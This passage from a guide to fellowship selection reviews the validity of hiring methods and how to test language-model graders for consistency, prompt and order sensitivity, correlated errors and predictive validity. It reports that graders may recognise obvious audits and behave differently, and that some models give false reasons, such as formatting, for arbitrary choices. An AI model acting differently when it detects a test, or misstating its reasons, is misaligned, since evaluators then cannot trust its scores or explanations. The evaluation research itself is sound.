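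Most fellowships are too small for empirical keying. Their rubrics are closer to rational keys, because staff decide from experience what deserves a high score. Rational keys predict less well on average, but Hough and Oswald report that in a 2022 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues, they did about as well as empirical keys when the performance ratings matched what the biodata questions were meant to measure. A small programme can therefore gain more from matching its questions closely to its criterion than from searching a short list of former fellows for patterns.

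A grader could also turn free text into biodata. If an applicant describes a failed project, the grader might record who discovered the problem, whether the applicant ran another test and whether the project continued. Staff can check each entry against the text more easily than they can check a single score for "resilience".

### How well the methods predict

For more than two decades, the standard comparison of selection methods was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues published revised estimates in 2022 and discussed their practical meaning in 2023. Each estimate is the correlation between a method's scores and overall job performance. Sackett and colleagues corrected the correlations for noise in the performance ratings, and for range restriction where they saw a sound basis for it.

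| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised average | Standard deviation across settings | Lower end of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .19 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .13 | .23 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Biodata, rationally keyed | – | .22 | .06 | .14 |
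| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

A job knowledge test covers the facts and methods the work requires, and a general mental ability test measures many kinds of reasoning. The 1998 figure for biodata combines both kinds of scoring key.

Validity varies widely around these averages from one setting to another. The middle 80% of validities for structured interviews runs from .18 to .66. A structured interview near the bottom of that range would rank about 56% of random pairs of applicants correctly, and one near the top about 73%. An average unstructured interview also ranks about 56% correctly, so a poor structured interview may be no better. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer empirically keyed biodata, which have a slightly lower average validity but a range that starts higher.

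Some of the variation probably comes from how carefully organisations design their methods. Sackett and colleagues give the example of assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs do a series of exercises under observation. Ratings predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers than when they included only one of these groups. Other variation comes from differences between jobs, and from studies that define "overall performance" differently or don't define it at all.

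A programme should expect to observe lower correlations than those in the table because performance ratings are noisy. Sackett and colleagues generally assumed a reliability of .60, at which a validity of .42 would appear as about .33.

Combining methods improves validity. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of up to five common methods and got .47 with their revised figures, compared with .51 with the older ones. The revision therefore lowers the estimated validity of single methods much more than that of well-chosen combinations. Group differences matter as well as validity, since reasoning tests and work samples produce larger average score differences between Black and white Americans than structured interviews do.

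### Why the estimates fell

The main reason is a mistake in how researchers had corrected for range restriction. The correction depends on how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among the people in the study. If U is the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those studied, the formula for the simplest case is

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

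Suppose a study finds a correlation of .25. The corrected figure is .36 if scores vary 1.5 times as much among applicants as in the study's sample, and .26 if they vary only 1.05 times as much.

The right value of U depends on the study's design. In a predictive study, researchers usually score applicants, wait, and then measure how well those hired perform. If the employer used the scores to choose them, U can be large. In a concurrent study, researchers test current employees, whom the employer almost always chose in some other way. Few concurrent studies have data on applicants, so researchers took the average U from predictive studies and applied it to all studies. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent.

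A calculation shows why U is usually smaller in a concurrent study. Suppose an employer hired the top 10% of applicants on an interview, and a psychologist later gives the new staff a reasoning test. The variance of interview scores among those hired is about 17% of the variance among all applicants. If interview and reasoning scores correlate at r, the standard deviation of reasoning scores among those hired is

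√(1 − r² × (1 − .17))

times what it was among applicants. With r = .50, the spread shrinks by only about 11%. With r = .70 it shrinks by about 23%. If the employer had selected on the reasoning test itself, r would be 1 and the spread would shrink by about 59%.

Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating U, a rule they call the principle of conservative estimation. Most of the falls in the table come from this decision, although newer studies also changed some figures.

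### The dispute over the revision

The critics mostly accept that range restriction should influence the estimates, but disagree about how much of it the concurrent studies had. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identified conditions in which it can be substantial. Sackett and colleagues agree that such conditions exist, for example when an employer hires no more than a tenth of applicants using a method that correlates above .70 with the one under study, but they doubt that the average study is like this. Their reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), also denies that they oppose corrections in general, and recommends making them whenever the necessary information exists.

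Other critics cited a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues to argue that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities, which would suggest similar restriction. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis separated predictive studies by whether employers had used the test to select people. For tests of mental ability, the average observed correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where employers had not used the test, and .26 where they had. This pattern supports the revision, since the correlation is lowest where restriction should be greatest.

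The reply also reexamines Hunter's original evidence on mental ability, which came from a large set of studies of a US government aptitude test. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he estimated the spread of their scores by pooling employees from many jobs. He concluded that it was about 50% larger than the spread among employees in a single job. Sackett and colleagues applied nearly the same method to a newer set of studies covering about 38,000 people, adjusted for the fact that applicants for one job vary less than workers in general, and found a difference of only 6%. A separate reanalysis of Hunter's older studies implies about 16% after the same adjustment. Both figures are far below 50%, though they don't show that range restriction was zero.

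Fine (2025) provides some indirect support from two large financial institutions. The same assessment predicted the same outcome about equally well among existing consumers and among applicants with an unrestricted range of scores. The samples (2,942 and 2,880 people) were consumers rather than employees, so the result may not apply to hiring.

Kulikowski's objection is harder to answer for research roles. He argues that employers who give no ability test still select for mental ability when they look at education and interview performance, and that people also tend to move into jobs that match their ability. He also notes that Schmidt and Hunter's .51 referred to jobs of medium complexity, while the revised figure of .31 mixes jobs of different complexity. Mental ability has generally predicted performance better in more complex jobs, so .31 could be too low for research.

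A newer meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues, covering 113 studies from this century, found that mental ability tests had an average validity of only .23 after corrections. Sackett and colleagues calculate that leaving these tests out of a combination of six methods would reduce the combination's validity from .61 to .56, whereas the older estimates implied a fall from .66 to .46. They still consider ability tests the best available predictor of how well people learn in long, expensive training. A fellowship that mainly teaches beginners may therefore have more reason to use an ability test than a laboratory that hires experienced researchers.

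In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) make two objections to the ranking. Some figures include a correction for range restriction and others don't, so a gap between two methods may partly reflect the correction. The ranking also mixes methods, such as interviews, with qualities, such as mental ability, although an interview can measure mental ability too. Bobko and colleagues would correct all predictors in the same way and estimate the validity of each method separately for each quality it measures.

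Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) respond in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that "conservative estimation" refers only to their narrow rule about corrections, and that most of these complaints concern other choices. Uneven corrections are still a good reason not to take small differences in the table seriously, and the gap between .42 for structured interviews and .38 for biodata is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

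Research on interviews is moving towards the more detailed estimates that Bobko and colleagues want. In *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025) meta-analyse the validity of interviews for separate qualities. They distinguish task performance (how well someone does the core work) from contextual performance (which includes helping colleagues). A fellowship can apply the same idea by scoring research judgement and collaboration separately, then comparing each score with the part of the mentor's rating that it should predict.

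The published studies may also be unrepresentative, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. In a 2012 re-estimate of interview validity, Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt adjusted for both this bias and indirect range restriction. They wrote that no published research had previously combined the two adjustments. It is therefore hard to know whether any single figure is too high or too low.

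### Using these figures for a language model grader

These estimates come from interviews, tests and questionnaires scored by people or against a fixed key, not from language model graders. Most of the jobs were ordinary ones, and the usual criterion was a supervisor's rating of overall performance. Sackett and colleagues say their work does not cover newer methods such as automated scoring of essays or recorded video interviews. Even for conventional methods, they recommend using the averages to guide the choice of predictors, not as the validity to expect in a particular organisation.

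A fellowship that uses a model to score written answers to interview questions therefore cannot claim a validity of .42, because it has changed the scorer, the form of the answers, the kind of job and probably the criterion. Suppose trained interviewers would achieve .42 with the same questions, and the grader's scores correlate .70 with theirs. If the grader's scores predict performance only through what they share with the interviewers' scores, the grader's validity is about .29. If the questions are poor and the interviewers would achieve only .18, the grader's validity falls to about .13.

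The figures are still useful for choosing what to ask. The fellowship could replace the CV and motivation essay with the question about a failed project, the flawed experiment and a short biodata questionnaire. A language model grader would score the first two, and ordinary software could apply the key to the questionnaire. Staff could keep live structured interviews for the final round, when there are few enough applicants for them to ask follow-up questions.

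How much the fellowship gains from combining scores depends on how strongly they correlate with each other. For two scores with validities r₁ and r₂ and equal weight, the validity of the total is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

where r₁₂ is the correlation between them. If the project question had a validity of .42 and the critique .33, and the two correlated .30, the total would have a validity of about .47. If they correlated .80, it would be about .40, which is worse than using the project question alone.

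A single grader can push the scores towards that second case by rewarding the same writing style in both answers. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt stops a good answer to one question from influencing the score for the other, but it won't remove a preference for a certain style. Checklists should help, because a grader that has to look for three specific flaws has less room to reward fluent writing. The fellowship can also test for the problem by comparing how strongly the two scores correlate when the model grades the answers and when people do.

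## Checking that the grader is consistent and responds to the right things

A fellowship can find many of a grader's faults before it has any data on how fellows perform. It needs some old applications, staff who can score a sample by hand, and a grader it can run many times. The cheapest check is to score the same application repeatedly. The most informative is to change one fact in an application and see whether the score for the relevant criterion changes.

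### Scoring the same application again

Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but scores can vary even at a temperature of zero. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a July audit, collected 4,600 ratings from nine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models set to a temperature of zero or the lowest available. The models rated written answers to ten common interview questions, such as how the applicant had dealt with failure, on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire".

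The audit measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between answers. It ranged from .85 for GPT-5.4-pro to .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Erratic ratings lower this figure, but so does giving almost every answer the same rating, because the ratings then vary little between answers. The second reason may explain GPT-5.4-mini's .34, since its average rating barely changed from one question to the next.

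The models also used little of the scale. They rated 77% of answers "Leaning Hire", 14% "Leaning No Hire" and 8% "Hire", and almost never used either end. One way to count the categories in effective use is

e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

and p is the share of ratings in each category. Five equally common ratings would give 5, and these shares give 2.03. The audit probably exaggerates the problem, because all ten answers came from a popular online collection of good examples and may really have been similar in quality. The prompt also listed the five labels without explaining what earned each one. A fellowship should repeat the check with its own rubric, and include some terrible answers and some excellent ones.

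Averaging several runs removes much of the random variation. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six models score answers by aspiring school principals in Tennessee. They ran each model 50 times on a trial set and found that about ten runs were enough for a stable average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten runs would raise reliability from .16 to .66, or from .34 to .84, if errors are independent across runs.

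Variation between runs matters most near a cut-off. Suppose an applicant's scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 16 out of 25 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single run would put this applicant below a cut-off of 15 about 25% of the time, and an average of ten runs would do so about 2% of the time. Averaging does not correct mistakes that the model makes on every run.

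### Changing the wording, layout and order

Staff should next reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Castleman and colleagues did this when they tested whether models choose the better-qualified of two candidates for software engineering jobs. GPT-5 was right in 94% of pairs with all three versions of the prompt. The accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, fell from 96% to 69% when a person reworded the prompt.

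Background information in the prompt can change scores too. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, gave Claude, GPT and Gemini models ten copies of the same résumé for a product management job. GPT's average score was 50.5 out of 100 when it saw only the job description, 76.1 when the prompt also described a multinational employer, and 77.8 when it described a startup. Claude's average hardly changed. A shift that affects every applicant equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can move a whole group of applicants across a fixed cut-off. The fellowship should therefore freeze its prompt before scoring the first application.

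*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether layout and style affect how models compare candidates. Chen and Xiao wrote 102 artificial candidate profiles and turned each into five résumés, which were bulleted, wordier, in paragraphs, in polished prose, or jumbled in the way file conversion can jumble text. Software checked that every version kept the same facts. Giving both candidates in a pair the same new presentation changed the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. Only a fifth of the pairs were evenly matched, so some of the changes must have affected pairs with a clearly better candidate. All the models were small and have since been superseded, and larger ones may be more consistent.

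If the grader sees more than one application at a time, staff also need to shuffle them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) reran part of Castleman and colleagues' test on four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download. All four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last.

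Other models have the opposite bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that the models favoured whichever candidate came first. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, a fellowship can't apply a standard correction for order. It can run each comparison in both orders and count the result as a tie if the winner changes, or avoid the problem by scoring applications one at a time.

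### Comparing and combining models

Grading the same answers with a second model can show how much the scores depend on the choice of grader. In the July audit, GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them "Leaning Hire" every time. The audit also reports that some models from the same company ranked the ten answers less similarly (a correlation of .25) than models from different companies did (up to .87). But with only ten answers, a correlation of .25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.45 to .76.

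The same score can also mean different things when it comes from different models. Roy and colleagues asked each model for a score out of 100 and a decision to shortlist or reject, then found the cut-off score that best reproduced that model's decisions. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fellowship that switches models, even to a newer version from the same company, should repeat its checks and set the cut-off again.

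It is tempting to average several models so that their mistakes cancel out. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose k models have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging n models with independent errors would give σ²/n, so the k models are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. On one set of sentences, the panel's majority vote was right 78%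 of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84% of the time.

Better models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three recent models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors correlated .56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. If errors in application scores were equally correlated and each model's typical error were 2 points, averaging the three scores would reduce it to about 1.7 points, compared with about 1.2 if the errors were independent.

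The evidence closest to hiring comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 models, all now superseded, rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human rating. These errors correlated at about .65 for typical pairs of models from different companies, and more strongly for accurate models. The true correlation is probably lower, because a mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model.

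Adding weaker models to a panel may not make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added eight other models to the three recent ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent models instead of 1.4, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%). A fellowship would probably learn more by paying a person to read uncertain cases. It also shouldn't treat agreement between three models as three separate opinions. In Kohli's study, even unanimous verdicts from all nine models were wrong about 9% of the time.

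### Comparing the grader with trained people

Several people should independently score the same sample, using the grader's rubric and without seeing its scores. Staff first need to know how well these people agree with each other, because a grader can't be expected to agree closely with scorers who disagree among themselves. In Varshney and Ganuthula's study, three experienced recruiters gave the same résumé average scores of 42.5, 60 and 62.5. The models usually scored higher than the recruiters, but one recruiter gave every candidate zero in some later rounds, possibly from fatigue, so the study is a poor guide to how experts and models differ.

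Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, had a larger sample of 1,001 answers from applicants to university healthcare courses. Trained assessors had scored the answers for nine qualities, such as empathy, on a seven-point scale. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals

1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

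so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The squaring makes one error of two points count as much as four errors of one point.

Huynh and colleagues improved the grader in stages. On one question, a prompt that asked for all nine scores at once reached a kappa of .22. Adding a poor, an average and a good scored example raised it to .36. A fourth or fifth example lowered it, because the model began to copy the last example's score. Removing filler words from the transcripts and giving each quality its own prompt raised it to .53. Across all four questions, the final method reached .62 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compared with .32 for the best of the smaller models they had trained on the assessors' scores.

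The choice of model mattered about as much as the method. With the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached .62 but GPT-5 reached only .43, perhaps because Huynh and colleagues developed the prompts on Llama models. These models are all from 2025, so current ones may rank differently. The assessors watched the applicants on video, while the models received only transcripts.

Kappa is not enough by itself. Since 85% of the assessors' scores were 4, 5 or 6, giving everyone a 5 would have produced an average squared error of about 1.1, lower than GPT-5's 1.25. But a grader that gives everyone a 5 has a kappa of 0 and is useless for selection. Huynh and colleagues describe their method as about as reliable as human experts, but they base this on a comparison that used school essays. They don't report how well two assessors agreed on the interviews.

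Rubin and Grissom measured how closely human scorers agreed with each other. The aspiring principals in their study wrote about which of two teachers they would hire, and explained in an interview how they would fill vacancies. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-4o often agreed with the average human score more closely than the human scorers agreed with each other. A grader no better than one person could do this, because an average of several people's scores contains less noise than one person's score. If any two people's scores correlate .60, a grader exactly as good as one more person would correlate about .70 with the average of three others.

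Agreement was better on concrete points, such as whether an answer gave priority to academic achievement, than on how convincing the reasoning was. A fellowship's grader is therefore likely to do worse on "research judgement" than on whether an applicant found a specific flaw in an experiment. Examples in the prompt helped weaker models most. Rubin and Grissom also collected confidence ratings from the models, but about 90% fell between 0.6 and 1. Scores that change between runs are a better guide than these ratings to which applications staff should check by hand.

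Rubin and Grissom suggest that people need to score only a small share of the answers, at most about 30% of the written ones, to measure agreement well. But they based this on results averaged over 50 random samples of each size, and a fellowship will have only one sample. If it scores 40 applications by hand and finds a correlation of .70, the true value could easily be from .50 to .83. With 200 applications, the range narrows to about .62 to .77.

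Staff can also look for a halo effect by adding a question unrelated to the qualities they want. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, 117 people answered questions about critical thinking, collaboration, communication and leadership, plus one neutral question. The model's scores for the four qualities correlated with its score for the neutral answer, which suggests that it was partly rewarding a general way of responding. After the researchers removed the part of each score that the neutral score could explain, critical thinking and collaboration still appeared as separate qualities, but communication and leadership did not.

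### Editing one fact at a time

Editing an application can show why a grader gave it a particular score, which comparing scores can't. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job adverts and used a language model to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a base résumé that had all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, and added preferred ones to create a stronger candidate. To make pairs of equally qualified candidates, they had the base résumé reworded and added details that should make no difference, such as different names.

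Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés, in case a grader favoured its own writing. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with errors. Each grader could pick a candidate or decline to choose. "Criterion validity" was the share of unequal pairs in which the grader picked the stronger candidate, and "discriminant validity" was the share of equal pairs in which it declined.

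In each of the table's middle columns, the first figure is for résumés written by Claude and the second is for those written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

| Model | Correct when one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 93%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 98% |
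| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 94%, 96% | 98%, 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73%, 84% | 90%, 96% | 95%, 99% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74%, 82% | 93%, 97% | 96%, 99% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66%, 73% | 84%, 93% | 91%, 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50%, 59% | 74%, 90% | 86%, 97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 66%, 77% | 76%, 88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64%, 67% | 74%, 77% | 73%, 81% | 18% |

The two measures should be interpreted together, because a grader that always declined to choose would score 100% on equal pairs and 0% on unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B when candidates were one qualification apart, but nearly all of its errors were refusals to choose. The smaller model usually picked someone, even when the candidates were equally qualified. For the typical model, 93% of errors on unequal pairs were refusals.

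Most models still chose between equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time when the résumés included demographic details, and they sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting. If the system must always pick a winner, nobody can see which choices are arbitrary. A fellowship can let its grader answer "no clear difference" and send those cases to a person.

The models also did worse on real résumés, which Castleman and colleagues took from an online forum and edited in the same way. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5's share of correct choices fell from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. Larger and newer ones generally did better, so the best current models probably make fewer of these errors. Roy and colleagues' partial rerun didn't test this because it covers only open-weight models.

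The rerun does show that the form of the score matters. Roy and colleagues scored each of 210 résumés 20 times and found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than scores out of 5 or a simple yes or no. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three requirements, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time. Checklists could also miss changes. When three requirements were missing, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the gaps, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

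The fellowship in the earlier example could run the same kind of test on its question about a failed project. Staff would take 50 strong answers and delete the sentence that explains which check exposed the problem. The score for research judgement should fall from 5 towards 3, and scores for unrelated criteria should barely change. Staff would then make edits that should not affect any score, such as naming a different university, adding a paragraph of padding or having a language model polish the prose, since graders may favour machine-written text. If the grader responds correctly to all 50 deletions, its true failure rate for that kind of edit is probably below 6%.

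These tests can still miss problems, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always recognised an obvious audit and rated two applications as tied whenever their content was identical. Staff should mix edited applications in with ordinary ones instead of showing the grader two near-copies side by side.

### Why a grader can pass and still fail to predict performance

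In Castleman and colleagues' unequal pairs, one candidate simply has more qualifications than the other. Real applicants rarely compare so neatly. One may have three papers and a vague account of a failed project, while another has no papers and an excellent account of one. Most difficult selection decisions involve weighing such differences, and the test can't show whether a grader does this sensibly.

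A very simple program can pass these checks, even though nobody would expect it to recognise a good researcher. To test their own method, Chen and Xiao included a program that only matched phrases from the job's requirements and counted years of experience. It ranked every pair of unequally qualified candidates correctly and never changed its answer when the presentation changed. This was guaranteed because the researchers had built the candidates from the same phrases.

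Castleman and colleagues also base "criterion validity" on the job advert rather than on later performance, so they count a grader as correct if it prefers the candidate who meets more of the advert's criteria. If the advert asks for more years of experience, a grader scores better by preferring candidates who have them, even though experience is a very weak predictor of performance.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided the edited fact matters for the work. A grader that misses the loss of an essential skill, or changes its decision when the file format changes, adds errors that will weaken its predictions.

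## Whether machine scores predict later job performance

Some studies compare machine scores with supervisors' ratings, staff turnover or hiring decisions, while others compare them only with human scores of the same material. Supervisors' ratings come closest to what most organisations want to predict.

Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, counts nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection since 2016. The earliest, which Campion co-wrote, predicted only the ratings that hiring staff gave to applications. Later studies predicted turnover among schoolteachers and warehouse workers, and supervisors' ratings of managers, technical professionals and call-centre staff. Campion concludes that machine scores predict performance about as well as mental ability tests, whose validity the review puts at .20 before corrections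 and .40 after. The lower figure is the safer guide because most of the increase must come from a large correction for range restriction, the kind that Sackett and colleagues dispute. Correcting .20 for ratings with a reliability of .52 raises it only to .28.

### High agreement, low validity

Most of these studies used models that researchers had trained on human scores. One of the most informative is *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, by Liu, McNeney and colleagues, all seven of whom worked at Amazon. They invited 9,940 interns and recent graduates whom the company had hired as software engineers, research scientists, product managers and other professionals. The 3,174 who took part recorded spoken answers, averaging 43 seconds each, to five workplace scenarios. Forty trained psychologists scored them on seven interpersonal and decision-making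 skills, with at most six scoring any one person. Software then transcribed the recordings, and the researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to reproduce the average human scores.

On answers that it had not seen in training, the model's scores correlated .66 to .74 with the human scores. This is close to the maximum possible. A single psychologist's scores had a reliability of only .21 to .29, so an average of five or six would typically have a reliability of .65 to .70, and even a perfect measure of the skill would correlate only about .8 with it. (The paper gives a reliability of .91 to .94, but that matches an average of all 40 psychologists.)

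Managers also rated the performance of 290 people whose answers the researchers had kept out of training.

| Score | Correlation with overall performance | Correlation with interpersonal and decision-making performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | .13 | .14 |
| Average machine score | .12 | .15 |
| Number of words spoken | −.01 | .02 |

For individual skills, the model's scores correlated with the managers' ratings at .08 to .21. The model reproduced the psychologists' scores well, but even a perfect copy of those scores would have had a validity of only .13 for overall performance. With its validity of .12, the model would rank the better performer higher in about 54% of random pairs.

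The participants had already passed Amazon's tests and structured interviews, which probably lowered the correlations. Liu and colleagues estimate that the correlation of .12 would be .23 after correcting for this and for noise in the managers' ratings. They also suggest that the seven skills may have been too narrow. With only 290 people, the uncorrected correlation could easily be anywhere from 0 to .23.

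A score with low validity can still be useful if it adds information that other tests don't provide. Among 135 people in one job, Amazon's existing tests explained 2.4% of the variance in performance, and adding the machine scores raised this to 5.2%. That is equivalent to a correlation rising from about .15 to .23, although the gain was only just statistically significant.

The recruitment software company HireVue reports a higher validity than Amazon, although its machine scores agreed no more closely with human ratings. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, trained models to score transcripts of recorded interviews for 15 competencies, such as problem solving. The interviews were with real applicants instead of volunteers. The machine scores correlated .66 on average with human ratings, and their average uncorrected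 validity in five organisations was .24, twice Amazon's overall figure.

The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Campion describes HireVue's employees as call-centre and maintenance staff, and companies may select such staff less narrowly than Amazon selects graduates. HireVue asked about past behaviour as well as hypothetical situations. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which has a commercial interest in a good result. The models also distinguished poorly between competencies, since scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average, nearly as strongly as machine scores correlated with human scores.

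### Language models without special training

A fellowship that gives its rubric to a general-purpose model is using a grader that has not been trained on scored answers to the fellowship's questions. Few published studies compare this kind of grader's scores with supervisors' ratings or other records of people's work.

*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, comes fairly close to addressing this question. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about how they had behaved at work, three for each of five personality traits. The university researchers gave Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 each question and answer with a scoring guide but no scored examples. Its scores correlated on average .68 with those of trained raters for the students and .73 for the adults, about as well as the scores from Amazon's specially trained model.

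Llama's scores did not improve predictions of job performance beyond what a personality questionnaire achieved. They did help predict how often people reported doing things like helping new colleagues. For example, the agreeableness scores explained an extra 4% of the variance among the students and 8% among the adults. But the study tested scores on five traits against six outcomes in two samples, and about three of those 60 tests would look significant by chance.

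The outcomes are also weak evidence about performance, because all of them were self-reported. "Job performance" was the average of three statements such as "I am very competent at what I do." Someone may agree with that statement because they are confident rather than competent, so the lack of a link between Llama's scores and these ratings doesn't show that the scores were useless.

Better data may exist. To develop the chatbot, Sylvara and colleagues used recorded interviews with 203 working adults in Switzerland. The recordings came from an earlier study that had asked for supervisors' contact details to collect ratings from them. Sylvara and colleagues used these interviews only for training and to try out the prompt, where Llama's scores correlated .48 on average with the interviewers' ratings. Comparing Llama's scores with the supervisors' ratings would have been a much more direct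 test.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, an Auburn University dissertation, Couvillion (2025) trained conventional models on answers from 636 employees, then compared them with prompted language models on 103 employees taking part-time MBA classes in China. The language models' scores agreed better with other measures of the same competencies and added more to the prediction of an outcome. This is encouraging for organisations with no training data, but the better grader may still predict weakly. The sample is also small enough that an observed correlation of .20 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to .38.

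Other studies measure only how closely machine scores agree with human ones. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared several models' scores of interview transcripts with the average scores of three HR managers, and found that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest. Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recorded video interviews.

### Field experiments with real applicants

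Three large experiments followed people who had applied for real jobs: *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) and *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). The machines performed different tasks in these experiments, though news reports could easily describe all three as evidence that "AI interviews work".

| Experiment | What the machine did | What people did | Main outcomes | Funding and company ties |
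|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants | Scored the interviews and made the hiring decisions | Offers, job starts and one month's retention | University, Swiss public and Google Cloud funding; a recruitment firm supplied the data, and Jabarian later took an unpaid post there |
| Aka and colleagues | Interviewed applicants and rated their skills | Chose the finalists, interviewed them and decided | Passing the final interview | Two of the four authors work for micro1, which runs the interview system |
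| Avery and colleagues | Scored recorded answers | Scored the same answers separately | New job, employment and seniority about a year later | Australian Research Council; a commercial platform produced the machine scores |

Jabarian and Henkel studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, according to Zhao and Wei. Human recruiters and an AI voice agent followed the same interview guide, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive an offer (9.73%, compared with 8.70% of the others) and 17% more likely to start the job and stay at least a month.

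Most of that 17% came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those with an AI interview were only 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. There is no sign that making more offers lowered the quality of the people hired, though it easily could have. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the hired workers were no less productive.

The AI's interviews covered more topics on average, and their transcripts showed more of the features that predicted offers after human interviews. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews higher scores, but relied on them less and gave more weight to a language test. The scores may also have differed because recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they scored, but only read the AI's. The experiment is good evidence that AI can collect information for people to judge, but it does not test whether AI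 can judge that information, because human recruiters did all the scoring.

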